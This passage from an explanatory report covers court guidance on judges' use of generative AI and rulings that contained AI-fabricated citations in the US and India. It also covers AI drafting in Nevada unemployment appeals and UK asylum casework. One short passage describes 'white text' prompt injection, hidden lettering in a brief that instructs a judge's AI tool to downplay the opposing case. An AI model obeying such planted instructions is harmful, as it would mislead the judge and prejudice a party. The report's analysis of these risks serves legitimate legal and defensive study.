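| Ireland, 2025 | Speeches, administrative and routine tasks | Research the judge cannot verify; legal analysis |
| Victoria, 2026 | Approved tools for summaries, chronologies, research and proofreading | Judicial decision-making |
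| Federal Court of Canada, 2023 | Verified AI output in other work | Making judgments and orders, unless the court first consults the public |
| Brazil, 2025 | Support for the judge's work | Replacing the judge's decision |
| Sedona guidelines, 2025 | Research with suitable tools, summaries, routine orders, editing | Replacing the judge's judgment |
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Experiments; local courts can define the tasks | Delegating decisions |
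| *Judicious Judge's Guide*, 2026 | Summaries, routine orders, editing, checking authorities | Weighing evidence, judging credibility, researching facts outside the record |

### Who checks the output

The English guidance states the common principle most directly: judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". They must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. Ireland's guidance tells judges to verify it independently, and Dixon and colleagues require a human to verify it. The American interim guidance also holds those who approve the use of AI accountable for the work.

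A judge who signs a clerk's draft is responsible for its citations even if nobody checked them, but most guidance does not specify who should. The English guidance asks judges to discuss AI use with their staff. In Washington, D.C., the DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* (2025) lets supervisors require staff to report AI use. Asking matters because students who work for judges may have learned to write with AI at law school and assume that judges allow it, a risk raised in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

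A summary is harder to check than a citation, because a judge must read the whole document to find out whether the summary left out a party's best argument. English judges "must always read the underlying documents", and Victoria does not accept summaries as a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence. If judges follow these rules, a summary saves them less time than it seems to, but it can still help them find their way around a large file. In *Judging AI* (2025), the judge in a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence suggests that AI could ease that burden.

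Parties can also tamper with summaries. The English guidance warns about "white text", which is white lettering on a white background that software can read but a person cannot see. A party could use it in a brief to tell the judge's AI tool to play down the other side's case. A judge who reads the brief may notice that the summary does not match it.

### An English tax judge's account of using AI

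In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) told the parties how he had used AI. The eleven appeals concerned tax on gains made through offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. At this stage he only had to decide whether HMRC, the tax authority, must hand over more documents, and both sides agreed that he could do so without a hearing.

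McNall wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarize the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the application suited this approach because the arguments were all in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He also noted that judges have a private version of Microsoft Copilot, which keeps their data confidential.

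The guidance did not require McNall to disclose any of this, but he considered it appropriate to do so. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material", and added that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

The decision does not reproduce the prompts or summaries, so the parties could check only the result. McNall listed the five submissions he had considered, went through the five categories of documents the taxpayers wanted, and gave reasons for granting or refusing each. A party whose argument was missing could have noticed and sought permission to appeal within 56 days. McNall's reasons are better evidence of his own judgment than his statement about AI, and the parties would have had them even without that statement.

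McNall relied on a higher tribunal's test, which requires that a fair reading of a decision show that the judge used independent judgment. An appeal court can apply that test without knowing whether the judge used AI. But a model can write reasons that look careful and address every argument, so the test may become less reliable as models improve.

### Should judges tell the parties?

Judges in England do not generally have to describe "the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, and New Zealand does not require judges to disclose AI use. Colombia requires judges and staff to state clearly whether they used AI in a decision and, if so, how and with which tools. In South Korea, a research society's guidelines ask for enough information when AI use significantly affects a criminal defendant's right to a defense.

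Resolution 615 of 2025, issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice, lets judges who draft with generative AI choose whether to mention it in the decision. The court's internal system must still log this use automatically for monitoring and possible audits.

| Guidance | Must the judge tell the parties? | Must anyone keep a record? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales | Not generally | No |
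| Sedona guidelines | Only if local rules require it | No |
| US federal interim guidance | The judge should consider it | No national requirement |
| Brazil | The judge may choose | Yes, an automatic log |
| Colombia | Yes, including how and which tools | Yes, in the disclosure itself |

A strong argument for disclosure is that parties should be able to answer whatever influences the decision. Dixon and colleagues warn that AI can give judges outside information that the parties "have not had an opportunity to address or rebut". If a judge asks a chatbot how long a truck takes to stop on a wet road, and the answer affects who wins, neither side can challenge that figure without knowing about it. American judges are also not allowed to discuss a case privately with one party or an outsider, and consulting a chatbot about the evidence comes close to that.

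The main argument against disclosure is that judges already get help without declaring it. Lebovits notes that judges have long relied on clerks and interns for first drafts, and that those writers also make mistakes. Nobody expects a ruling to identify the paragraphs a clerk wrote. Critics of the disclosure rules for parties have also pointed out that disclosure does not show whether the text is accurate. A losing party might appeal because the judge admitted using AI, which would discourage other judges from disclosing.

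The comparison with clerks works well when AI summarizes a brief or corrects grammar, because it is doing a clerk's job with material that the parties supplied. The comparison works badly when a judge asks a chatbot what a document proves, because the answer may draw on sources that the judge cannot identify. A clerk can usually tell the judge truthfully where a claim came from, but a chatbot may invent a source, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*.

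Judges should disclose AI use when it supplied facts or reasoning that the parties did not, ideally before the ruling so that the parties can respond. Newsom published his exchanges with the chatbots, which let readers test his method. The parties would learn little from routine disclosure that a judge used AI for proofreading.

Even so, the case for disclosure is stronger for judges than for lawyers, because the opponent can check a lawyer's brief before the ruling, while nobody outside the court sees the judge's draft. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare AI-generated text, so it would be hard to justify letting its own judges use such text without declaring it.

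### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not classified as high-risk. Some systems that only carry out a narrow or preparatory task are also exempt, which might cover a simple summarizing tool.

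Unlike most guidance for judges, the EU AI Act requires both disclosure and records. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and must build in automatic logging. A court that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, normally keep the logs for at least six months, and inform individuals when the system helps to make decisions about them.

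The definition depends on what the maker intends the system to be used for. A research product sold to courts would normally qualify. It is less certain that an ordinary chatbot qualifies when a judge asks it a legal question, although using one may be riskier.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. National authorities will enforce them, but the Act does not let those authorities interfere with judges' work on cases.

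### What guidance can achieve without enforcement

Most guidance for judges has no body to enforce it, partly because judges must be independent. An official who could inspect a judge's prompts might learn how the judge was leaning in a pending case. Appeal courts can correct a ruling, but only if someone appeals, and they rarely learn how the judge wrote it. Disciplinary bodies usually depend on complaints.

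Guidance for judges in the American federal courts is weak. The Administrative Office called its interim guidance "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts", and each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). By September 2026 the federal AI task force had made 30 recommendations, but the interim guidance was still unpublished, so litigants could not see it or complain that a judge had ignored it. In Victoria, the Human Rights Law Centre argued that such guidelines should be public, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

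Four months after the federal courts circulated their interim guidance, 24.1% of surveyed judges had no official AI policy for their staff. Another 33.3% permitted AI, 17.6% discouraged it and 20.4% formally prohibited it. These labels are not very informative, since one judge who prohibited AI still let clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of the judges, and another 15.7% were not sure whether training had been offered.

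California's binding rule on generative AI does not cover judges' work in deciding cases. Under rule 10.430, a court that does not ban generative AI must adopt a policy for its staff and for judges' tasks "outside of their adjudicative role", according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025). A separate standard with similar terms covers deciding cases, but California's judicial standards are recommendations.

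New York relies more on technical controls. Lebovits explains that the state's October 2025 policy requires judges and staff to take three courses before using generative AI, and to use only approved tools. The court system has blocked ChatGPT on its devices and keeps the prompts and responses from its Microsoft tools for audits. The training requirement is apparently not well known. In June 2026, the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state that mandated AI training for judges.

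A block works even on a judge who has never read the policy, but it does not cover the judge's own phone. The logs help only if someone reads them. New York's courts did not immediately explain how they would monitor compliance, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025).

Without records, it is very hard to show that a judge broke a rule on AI use. Lebovits calls detection software "notoriously inaccurate" and notes that a skilled user can edit out the usual signs of AI writing. He considers draft histories, emails and prompt logs the best evidence. Kerala requires courts to record each use of AI and how a human verified it. People will probably forget many of these entries if they have to make them by hand, so Brazil's automatic log seems more reliable.

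Guidance can still influence judges who want to follow it. McNall cited the English guidance and a senior judge's encouragement to use new tools, and he used AI only for summaries, on a secure system. Judges can also enforce rules on their own staff. One judge in the survey had made citing hallucinated cases a firing offense.

A court can also check its rulings without asking how judges wrote them or reading their prompts. Its staff could take a random sample of recent decisions and look up every citation. If 2% of the court's rulings contained an invented case, a sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. The check would find errors from clerks and lawyers as well as from AI. It would be better to look up the citations before the court issued each ruling, because the parties would not have to obey a decision based on a fake case.

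## Rulings that contained fabricated authority

Fabricated material has entered rulings through judges' own offices and through the parties, often in proposed orders. Appeal courts agree that judges should not rely on invented cases but disagree about whether a ruling that does so can stand.

### Two federal rulings that skipped review

On July 23, 2025, two American federal judges each removed a flawed ruling from the docket, the court's public record of a case. Someone on each judge's staff had used AI.

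On June 30, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a claim by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, summarized the list in a letter. The opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and misreported the outcomes of other cases. It also quoted two statements by the defendants that, according to their lawyers, nobody had accused them of making. In one, the company supposedly said that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These invented statements could do more damage than a made-up precedent, because the investors' case depended on what the company had told them.

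In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. His office already prohibited this, but only verbally, and so did the intern's law school under its own policy. The draft went onto the docket before his office's usual review, which has several levels and includes citation-checking software.

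Neals issued a new opinion on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the claim. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did. The footnote says that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but does not mention AI or the false quotations.

The other ruling was a July 20 order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi that temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, according to News From The States. The order referred to allegations, parties and declarations (written statements of evidence) that did not exist, ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. The defendants asked for a correction, the plaintiffs did not object, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

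At first Judge Wingate would not explain what had happened. He called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to put the original order back on the docket, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). After Grassley wrote to him in October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, someone had posted an unreviewed early draft.

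In response, Neals put his ban in writing for all clerks and interns and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. His staff also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Wingate's changes are probably more useful, since the intern in New Jersey had already broken a ban. Someone who has to print every case will notice when one does not exist. But printing cases would not have caught the invented parties and declarations in Wingate's order. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file.

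Both judges blamed the posting of an unreviewed draft, but neither letter explains who posted it or why the system allowed it. Extra review does not help if a draft can bypass it, so a court could require the judge to confirm personally that a ruling is final before anyone enters it on the docket.

### How invented cases get into proposed orders

The winning side's lawyer usually writes the proposed order, often reusing authorities from an earlier brief. If nobody questioned an invented case in the brief, the judge may have little reason to question it in the order. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, uses the term "citation laundering" for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents (*Citation Laundering*, 2026).

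Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed an early example in a divorce case. Sufyan Esaam had told his wife, Nimat Shahid, of the divorce only through a published notice. She later asked the trial court to reopen the case because she had moved to Texas and, she said, he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that cited two non-existent cases.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial court's order cited two fake cases. According to Watkins (2025), the order appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The lawyer's response ignored the point and cited 15 cases, of which 11 were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request for attorney's fees. The appeal court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. It made no finding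 about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the trial court's order, because it corrects legal errors and does not decide disputed facts.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the judge followed the law, which would probably have ended her appeal. On June 30, 2025, the appeals court held that the two fake cases overcame that presumption. It also found that it could not meaningfully review a decision with such an obvious defect. It therefore vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

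### *Payne v. State*

A Georgia court had sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder, false imprisonment and a firearm offense. She asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI to draft the state's briefs opposing the request and then a proposed order denying it. Leslie did not independently check the citations. On September 12, 2025, the trial judge issued an order that was largely Leslie's work.

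Payne appealed to the Supreme Court of Georgia, and in December Leslie filed another brief with false citations. The error in the trial judge's order came up at oral argument on March 18, 2026, six months after the ruling. The justices asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the version she sent to the trial judge. "No, your honor, I do not believe so," she said, adding that the order "was revised". The justices then pointed out that the same cases appeared in the state's earlier briefs.

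Two days later the justices ordered her to explain nine citations in the trial judge's order that either did not exist or did not support the stated point. On March 27 she admitted using AI for the briefs and the proposed order. She identified twelve more unsupported citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. The justices also found that two more bad citations from her briefs appeared in the judge's order, bringing its total to at least eleven.

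The court announced its decision in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* on May 5 (Land, 2026). It vacated the trial court's order and told that court to issue a new one without any fictitious or misattributed citations. Neither side's lawyer may draft the new order. The court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and admonished her and the district attorney's office, although two justices disagreed with the criticism of the office.

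Payne's conviction remains in place. She is again waiting for a ruling on her request for a new trial, as she was in September 2025, and the prosecutor's error has delayed her case by nearly eight months. Unlike *Shahid*, the decision does not require a new hearing, so the trial judge could replace the bad citations with real ones and reach the same result.

In June 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals found another order of this kind in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, which ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one invented case. The appeal court called it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of this. The trial judge probably signed the order before the Supreme Court warned judges in *Payne* to review proposed orders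 carefully, so the case does not show that judges ignored that warning.

### Better checks on proposed orders

A Georgia judge's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) requires anyone who uses AI on a brief or proposed order in his Atlanta courtroom to name the tool. They must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation exists and supports the point it is cited for.

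That rule would have applied to Leslie, but it would not cover a lawyer who copies a fake case without using AI. This may have happened in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the California dispute over a dog named Kyra in which the losing side's lawyer drafted the order and so gave up the right to complain about it. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* reports that Munoz's lawyer said one of the invented cases came from a Reddit thread her client had relied on. If so, the case went from a website to a client, to her lawyer, to the opposing lawyer's proposed order and finally to the judge.

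Judges could also apply Wingate's new practice to lawyers by requiring them to provide a copy of every case cited in a proposed order. The drafter would then have to find each case, including any taken from an opponent's letter.

### An Indian judge's first use of an AI tool

India's Supreme Court has dealt with two rulings that relied on false authorities. In both, the false material seems to have come from the judge or tribunal.

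The first case began as a property dispute in the city of Vijayawada. A court-appointed lawyer, called an advocate commissioner, had inspected the land, and the defendants asked the trial judge to reject the commissioner's report. She refused on August 19, 2025, citing four nonexistent decisions, one of which had the year 1071 in its reference.

The defendants challenged the order in the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which asked the judge to explain. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine. When she searched for them after the High Court's inquiry, she could not find any. Her explanation appears in the High Court's judgment, which the Indian Kanoon database lists under the wrong name, *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026). *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a litigant had cited the cases,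 but the judge's explanation contradicts this.

In January 2026 the High Court upheld her order. It held that an invented citation does not invalidate a ruling if the judge correctly stated and applied the law. The order would have been invalid if the false case had led her to misstate or misapply the law. The High Court then checked the law against real Supreme Court decisions, which treat a commissioner's report as evidence for the trial court to weigh. The defendants could still challenge the report at trial, so the order had not harmed their case.

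The defendants appealed again, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). On February 27, two justices of the Supreme Court of India wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, with legal consequences. They did not set the order aside, but they temporarily barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report. They also asked for the views of the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates the legal profession.

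"Misconduct" is a harsh word for what this judge did. She made an honest mistake with an unfamiliar tool and told the High Court about it when asked. A judge who expects disciplinary charges may be less candid, and without her report the High Court could not have known how the cases got into the order.

At a hearing on May 5, the justices asked the Bar Council to form a panel of experts. The request was oral, not a formal direction, according to Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment, Supreme Court asks BCI*. The justices scheduled the next hearing for May 26. No final ruling seems to have been reported since.

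### *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*

The same two justices went further on July 2, 2026, in a case about a bank loan that Pan India Utilities had failed to repay. Another company, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loan. The bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024.

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate reorganization had moved Essel's liabilities to another company and that the bank had given up the guarantee. The appeal tribunal rejected her case in September 2025, relying on a clause under which the guarantee would survive a merger. It also repeated, in a single paragraph, the first tribunal's citations of six Supreme Court decisions.

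In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), Singh's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that a tribunal's citations were fake and probably AI-generated. The justices checked all six themselves. Three did not exist. A fourth belonged to a real decision with a different name, and the paragraph quoted from it was invented. The last two were correct, but the tribunal had attributed nonexistent paragraphs to those decisions.

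The appeal tribunal missed the problems in all six, and the first ruling stood for 22 months.

The justices set aside both tribunals' decisions. They held that a ruling based directly or indirectly on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set it aside "even if an iota" of fake material entered the decision-making. They compared such material to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because nobody sees it until the harm is done.

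The justices sent the case back to the first tribunal for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to leave matters as they were in the meantime. They expressed no opinion on who should win. They said a lawyer commits misconduct by citing AI-generated judgments without verifying them, but used a milder phrase, "a serious lapse", for a judge who relies on them.

The rest of the judgment fits the facts less well, because it deals with lawyers' conduct, although the bank had sworn that its lawyer did not cite these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The justices observed that courts trust lawyers to cite real cases and that verifying every citation would be a hardship. They directed the Bar Council to form a committee, write a guiding principle and set out disciplinary action for lawyers who cite fakes. The judgment contains no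 order for tribunal members to check their research, and no inquiry into how these members did theirs.

Rules for judges may come from the Supreme Court's AI committee. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* reports that in June 2026 the committee published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts. Lawyers and parties also remain a source of errors. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that in October the Court flagged suspected fake judgments in a collection of cases filed by one side.

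### How courts have dealt with the rulings

In December 2024, an Indian tax tribunal in Bengaluru cited four non-existent judgments in its *Buckeye Trust* order. *Did Hallucinating AI Mess With a Tax Tribunal Order?* (Singh, 2025) reports that the tribunal withdrew the order a week later because of "inadvertent errors".

In the other case, a commercial court in Delhi ordered the airline Akasa Air to pay 10.8 million rupees to a travel agency over 640 canceled tickets. The airline argued on appeal that the court had used AI to draft its judgment, citing as evidence that the judgment attributed legal principles to real cases that do not contain them (Delhi High Court, 2026). ANI's *Delhi HC stays Rs 1.08 crore decree against Akasa Air* (2026) reports that the High Court suspended the payment order and raised concerns about the apparent use of AI.

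| Ruling | Likely source of the false material | Who raised it | What happened to the ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neals, New Jersey | Intern using ChatGPT | Losing side | Judge withdrew it and later reached the same result |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Law clerk using Perplexity | Losing side | Judge replaced it after three days |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | Probably the winning side's lawyer | Losing side, on appeal | Vacated, with a new hearing |
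| *Payne*, Georgia | Prosecutor's proposed order | Apparently the appeal court | Vacated, with a new order that neither side may draft |
| *Torres Campos*, California | Winning side's lawyer, then the losing side's proposed order | Losing side, on appeal | Upheld, because the losing side had given up the objection |
| *Buckeye Trust*, India | Unknown | Unknown | Tribunal withdrew it after a week |
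| *Gummadi*, India | Trial judge using AI | Losing side, on appeal | Upheld by the High Court; Supreme Court stopped use of the commissioner's report |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India | Apparently the tribunal's own research | Losing side, on second appeal | Set aside, with a fresh decision |
| *Akasa Air*, India | Alleged AI drafting by the trial court | Losing side, on appeal | Payment suspended during the appeal |

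The losing side raised the problem in seven of the nine cases. Losing parties have a strong reason to read the ruling closely, but they may need a lawyer and enough money to appeal.

Withdrawing the ruling is the fastest remedy. Wingate withdrew his in three days, while Singh had to take her case through two appeals. But withdrawal can hide what went wrong. Neals and Wingate both said they removed their rulings from public view so nobody would rely on them. They could have prevented that reliance by leaving each ruling on the docket with a warning across every page, as Judge Castel did with the fake opinion in *Mata*. Readers could then have compared the two versions. In Wingate's case they still can, but only because someone attached the original order to a later motion.

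### Must a ruling fall if the result was right?

The two Indian courts disagree about whether a ruling that uses invented precedent can stand. Under its test, the High Court upholds the ruling if real law supports it, but the Supreme Court held in July that any use of invented precedent invalidates a ruling. If the Supreme Court applies that rule in *Gummadi*, it will set aside the order even if the High Court was right about the law.

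American appeal courts normally uphold a correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reasons. Lawyers in some states call this the "tipsy coachman" rule, after a drunk driver who still gets his passengers home. Mixon argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that California should make an exception for fabricated authority. Under this exception, an appeal court would reverse the ruling without asking whether the error affected the result because, in Mixon's view, it cannot assess the ruling's reasoning when it cannot trust the authority cited.

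Mixon's argument is strongest where the judge could lawfully have reached more than one answer, as is often true when deciding who should keep a dog. If the judge relied on an invented case about how to choose, the appeal court cannot know what the judge would have decided without it. The appeal court in *Shahid* faced a similar difficulty because it had no transcript and no reliable reasons.

The argument is weaker on a pure question of law, because an appeal court can research the question itself and does not need to trust the trial judge's reasoning. The Andhra Pradesh High Court did this for the question about the commissioner's report. Sending the case back would have given the defendants the same result, supported by real citations.

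Automatic reversal also gives lawyers a good reason to check their proposed orders, because a single fake case would undo their client's win. Reversal seems fair in *Payne* and *Shahid*, where the winning side's lawyer apparently caused the problem. It is harder to justify in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, where the bank lost a ruling it had held for almost two years, although it had sworn that its lawyer did not cite the false cases.

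A strict rule could even reward the person responsible for the fabrication. If a judge asked the losing lawyer to write the order, that lawyer could put an invented case in it, wait for the judge to sign, and then appeal. The California court's decision in *Torres Campos* prevents this, although there is no sign that Torres's lawyer acted deliberately.

Fabrications can also be hard to separate from ordinary slips. Wingate's letter about accuracy gives two different numbers for the same case, and the *Payne* opinion in one place gives the wrong year for the court's own order. Nobody would call either document void. But if a tribunal mistypes a reference and puts a paraphrase inside quotation marks, the result may look much like an AI error. If one "iota" is enough to overturn a ruling, losing parties will have a reason to search long judgments for such mistakes and blame them on AI.

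The safer reading of the Supreme Court's phrase "no decision at all" is that a ruling containing fabricated authority binds the parties until a court sets it aside. Taken literally, the phrase might mean that people can ignore such a ruling or challenge it years after the deadline for appeal. The justices probably did not intend this, since they thought it necessary to set the tribunals' decisions aside.

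A better rule would presume that a ruling that cites fabricated authority must be set aside. The appeal court could uphold it only if the question was purely legal and real authorities clearly led to the same answer, which the court would set out in its own judgment. If the ruling depended on facts or on the judge's discretion, the appeal court would send the case back for a new decision. The judge should have to hear the parties again, because otherwise the judge could easily replace the citations and leave the rest unchanged. A party whose own lawyer had supplied the fake case could not use it to escape the ruling.

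Invented facts need a rule at least as strict as the one for invented precedents, because an appeal court can look up the right law but usually cannot take new evidence to find out what a witness would have said. The Supreme Court limited its July judgment to material presented "as if it were a court precedent", so the judgment does not clearly cover false quotations from a defendant or declarations that nobody made.

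## Decisions and rules drafted by government agencies

Government agencies, not courts, make most binding official decisions about individuals. They decide who gets unemployment benefits, asylum or permanent residence, and they also write regulations that bind whole industries. A decision about an individual usually depends on facts about that person, so an AI draft is more likely to do harm by inventing or omitting a fact than by inventing a precedent.

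### Fewer people read the draft

In a lawsuit, the opponent can check a filing before the judge relies on it. A visa applicant or asylum seeker usually has no opponent except the agency, and the official who decides may be the only person who reads the draft decision. Some agency disputes have two sides, as when an employer contests a former worker's claim for benefits, but neither side normally sees the decision until the official has issued it.

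Review after the decision is patchy, because an appeal depends on the person meeting a deadline, often without a lawyer, and some decisions carry no right of appeal. Without that right, the person can only ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably but does not usually decide the claim again. In English judicial reviews and Canadian immigration cases, the person needs the court's permission to start.

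### Duties to decide, explain and use the record

The official who holds a legal power must exercise it personally or through someone the law allows to act for them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence first. An agency can argue that an AI summary does the same job as a subordinate's memo. It can't defend an AI draft this way if the official signed it without considering the evidence, because then nobody with legal authority made the decision.

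That breach is hard to prove. Courts presume that officials did their jobs. Under the Supreme Court's fourth *Morgan* ruling, in 1941, American litigants can rarely question officials about how they reached a decision, so the written reasons are often the only evidence.

Many agencies must give reasons for their decisions, so that people know why they lost and can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. The reasons must also rest on the record, meaning the evidence and law properly before the official. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that the decision "must rest solely on the legal rules and evidence adduced at the hearing". An official who relies on an invented fact breaches this duty, even if they believe the fact is true.

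An official can't meet these duties without comparing the draft's reasons with the file, although none of the duties refers to AI or sets out how to check a draft.

### When the reasons cite something invented

A court reviewing an American agency decision normally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time. If a regulation relies on a non-existent safety study, the agency's lawyers can't defend it by producing a real study in court. A judge can set the regulation aside as arbitrary if its explanation contradicts the evidence. But the judge must also consider whether the error did any harm, so a false reference for an undisputed background point might not matter. Some courts leave a flawed regulation in force while the agency writes a better explanation.

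Canadian judges ask whether a decision is reasonable, and a flaw must be central or significant enough to make it unreasonable. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a case in which the Federal Court found that a citation to a non-existent source undermined an adjudicator's decision. The adjudicator had taken away the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016.

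In England, a decision can be unlawful if it rests on an important mistake about an established fact and the person affected did not cause the mistake. Asylum seekers often have a better remedy, because an appeal tribunal can weigh the evidence itself. The Law Platform describes a case in which a woman said her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned to Morocco. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, refused her claim, relying on a July 2021 policy note that supposedly showed Morocco could protect her.

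The Upper Tribunal judge could not find the Country Policy Information Note (CPIN) in public records, and the Home Office team responsible for such notes could not confirm that it existed. He concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He raised the possibility of AI use, but the reference would be equally worthless if a person had made it up.

The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* discusses *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which an applicant argued before Canada's Federal Court that an AI tool called Chinook had helped to refuse his work permit. The immigration department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays information from its files and uses no AI to make decisions. The judge held that an officer had made the decision and that the court should assess its reasonableness whether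 or not AI was involved.

This spares applicants from having to prove that an official used AI, which they could rarely do. But it helps only if the mistake appears in the reasons. If software leaves a crucial piece of testimony out of a summary and the official never notices, the reasons may look sound.

These tests are all less strict than the Indian Supreme Court's "iota" rule for the company law tribunal's invented precedents. That seems right for agencies, because reversing every decision with a trivial false reference would delay thousands of other people's claims.

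### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, state employees called referees hear appeals about unemployment benefits. The state has paid for a Google AI tool to draft their decisions. Gizmodo reported that the tool would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool would also check the relevant state law and write a ruling for the referee to approve. As of March 2026, the state planned to start using the tool within weeks.

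In a project description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, Nevada presented the tool as a way to free referees for "nuanced legal interpretation". But the tool also drafts that interpretation, so the referee checks the decision instead of writing it.

The Nevada Independent reported that, under the original plan, the tool would produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with an average of three hours for an employee. The agency later said that decisions took from 10 minutes to several hours without AI, and that human review would add 10 to 30 minutes to the AI's time. The tool therefore saves no time in the simplest cases but could save hours in a hard one. Not counting time for hearings, a referee who works 1,800 hours a year could write 600 decisions at three hours each or approve 3,600 drafts at 30 minutes each.

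A referee who held the hearing has an advantage over someone who sees only the draft, because the referee may remember testimony that the draft gets wrong. But the referee could not listen to an hour-long hearing again in 30 minutes, and after several hearings in a week may confuse one witness with another.

During tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said it had fixed both problems. The contract required the AI's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in at least 90% of cases, although the state wanted a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, referees would have to find 100 wrong decisions among every 1,000 drafts. If they caught 80 of them, 20 people or employers would still receive a wrong decision.

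The 90% target also seems to measure the outcome, not the reasons. A draft could correctly deny benefits to someone who quit a job but cite the wrong statute or describe testimony that nobody gave. Nevada should count those errors separately, since an appeal board or court will have to rely on the written reasons.

### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office uses one AI tool to summarize asylum interviews and another to search its policy notes on the countries people have fled. The interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages. A caseworker reads the summary and is supposed to read the transcript and other evidence before deciding the claim.

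The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a two-unit pilot of an AI tool that summarises transcripts. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group.

A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, so the screened summaries did not noticeably harm decisions. But caseworkers never saw the summaries that the specialists had rejected, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one.

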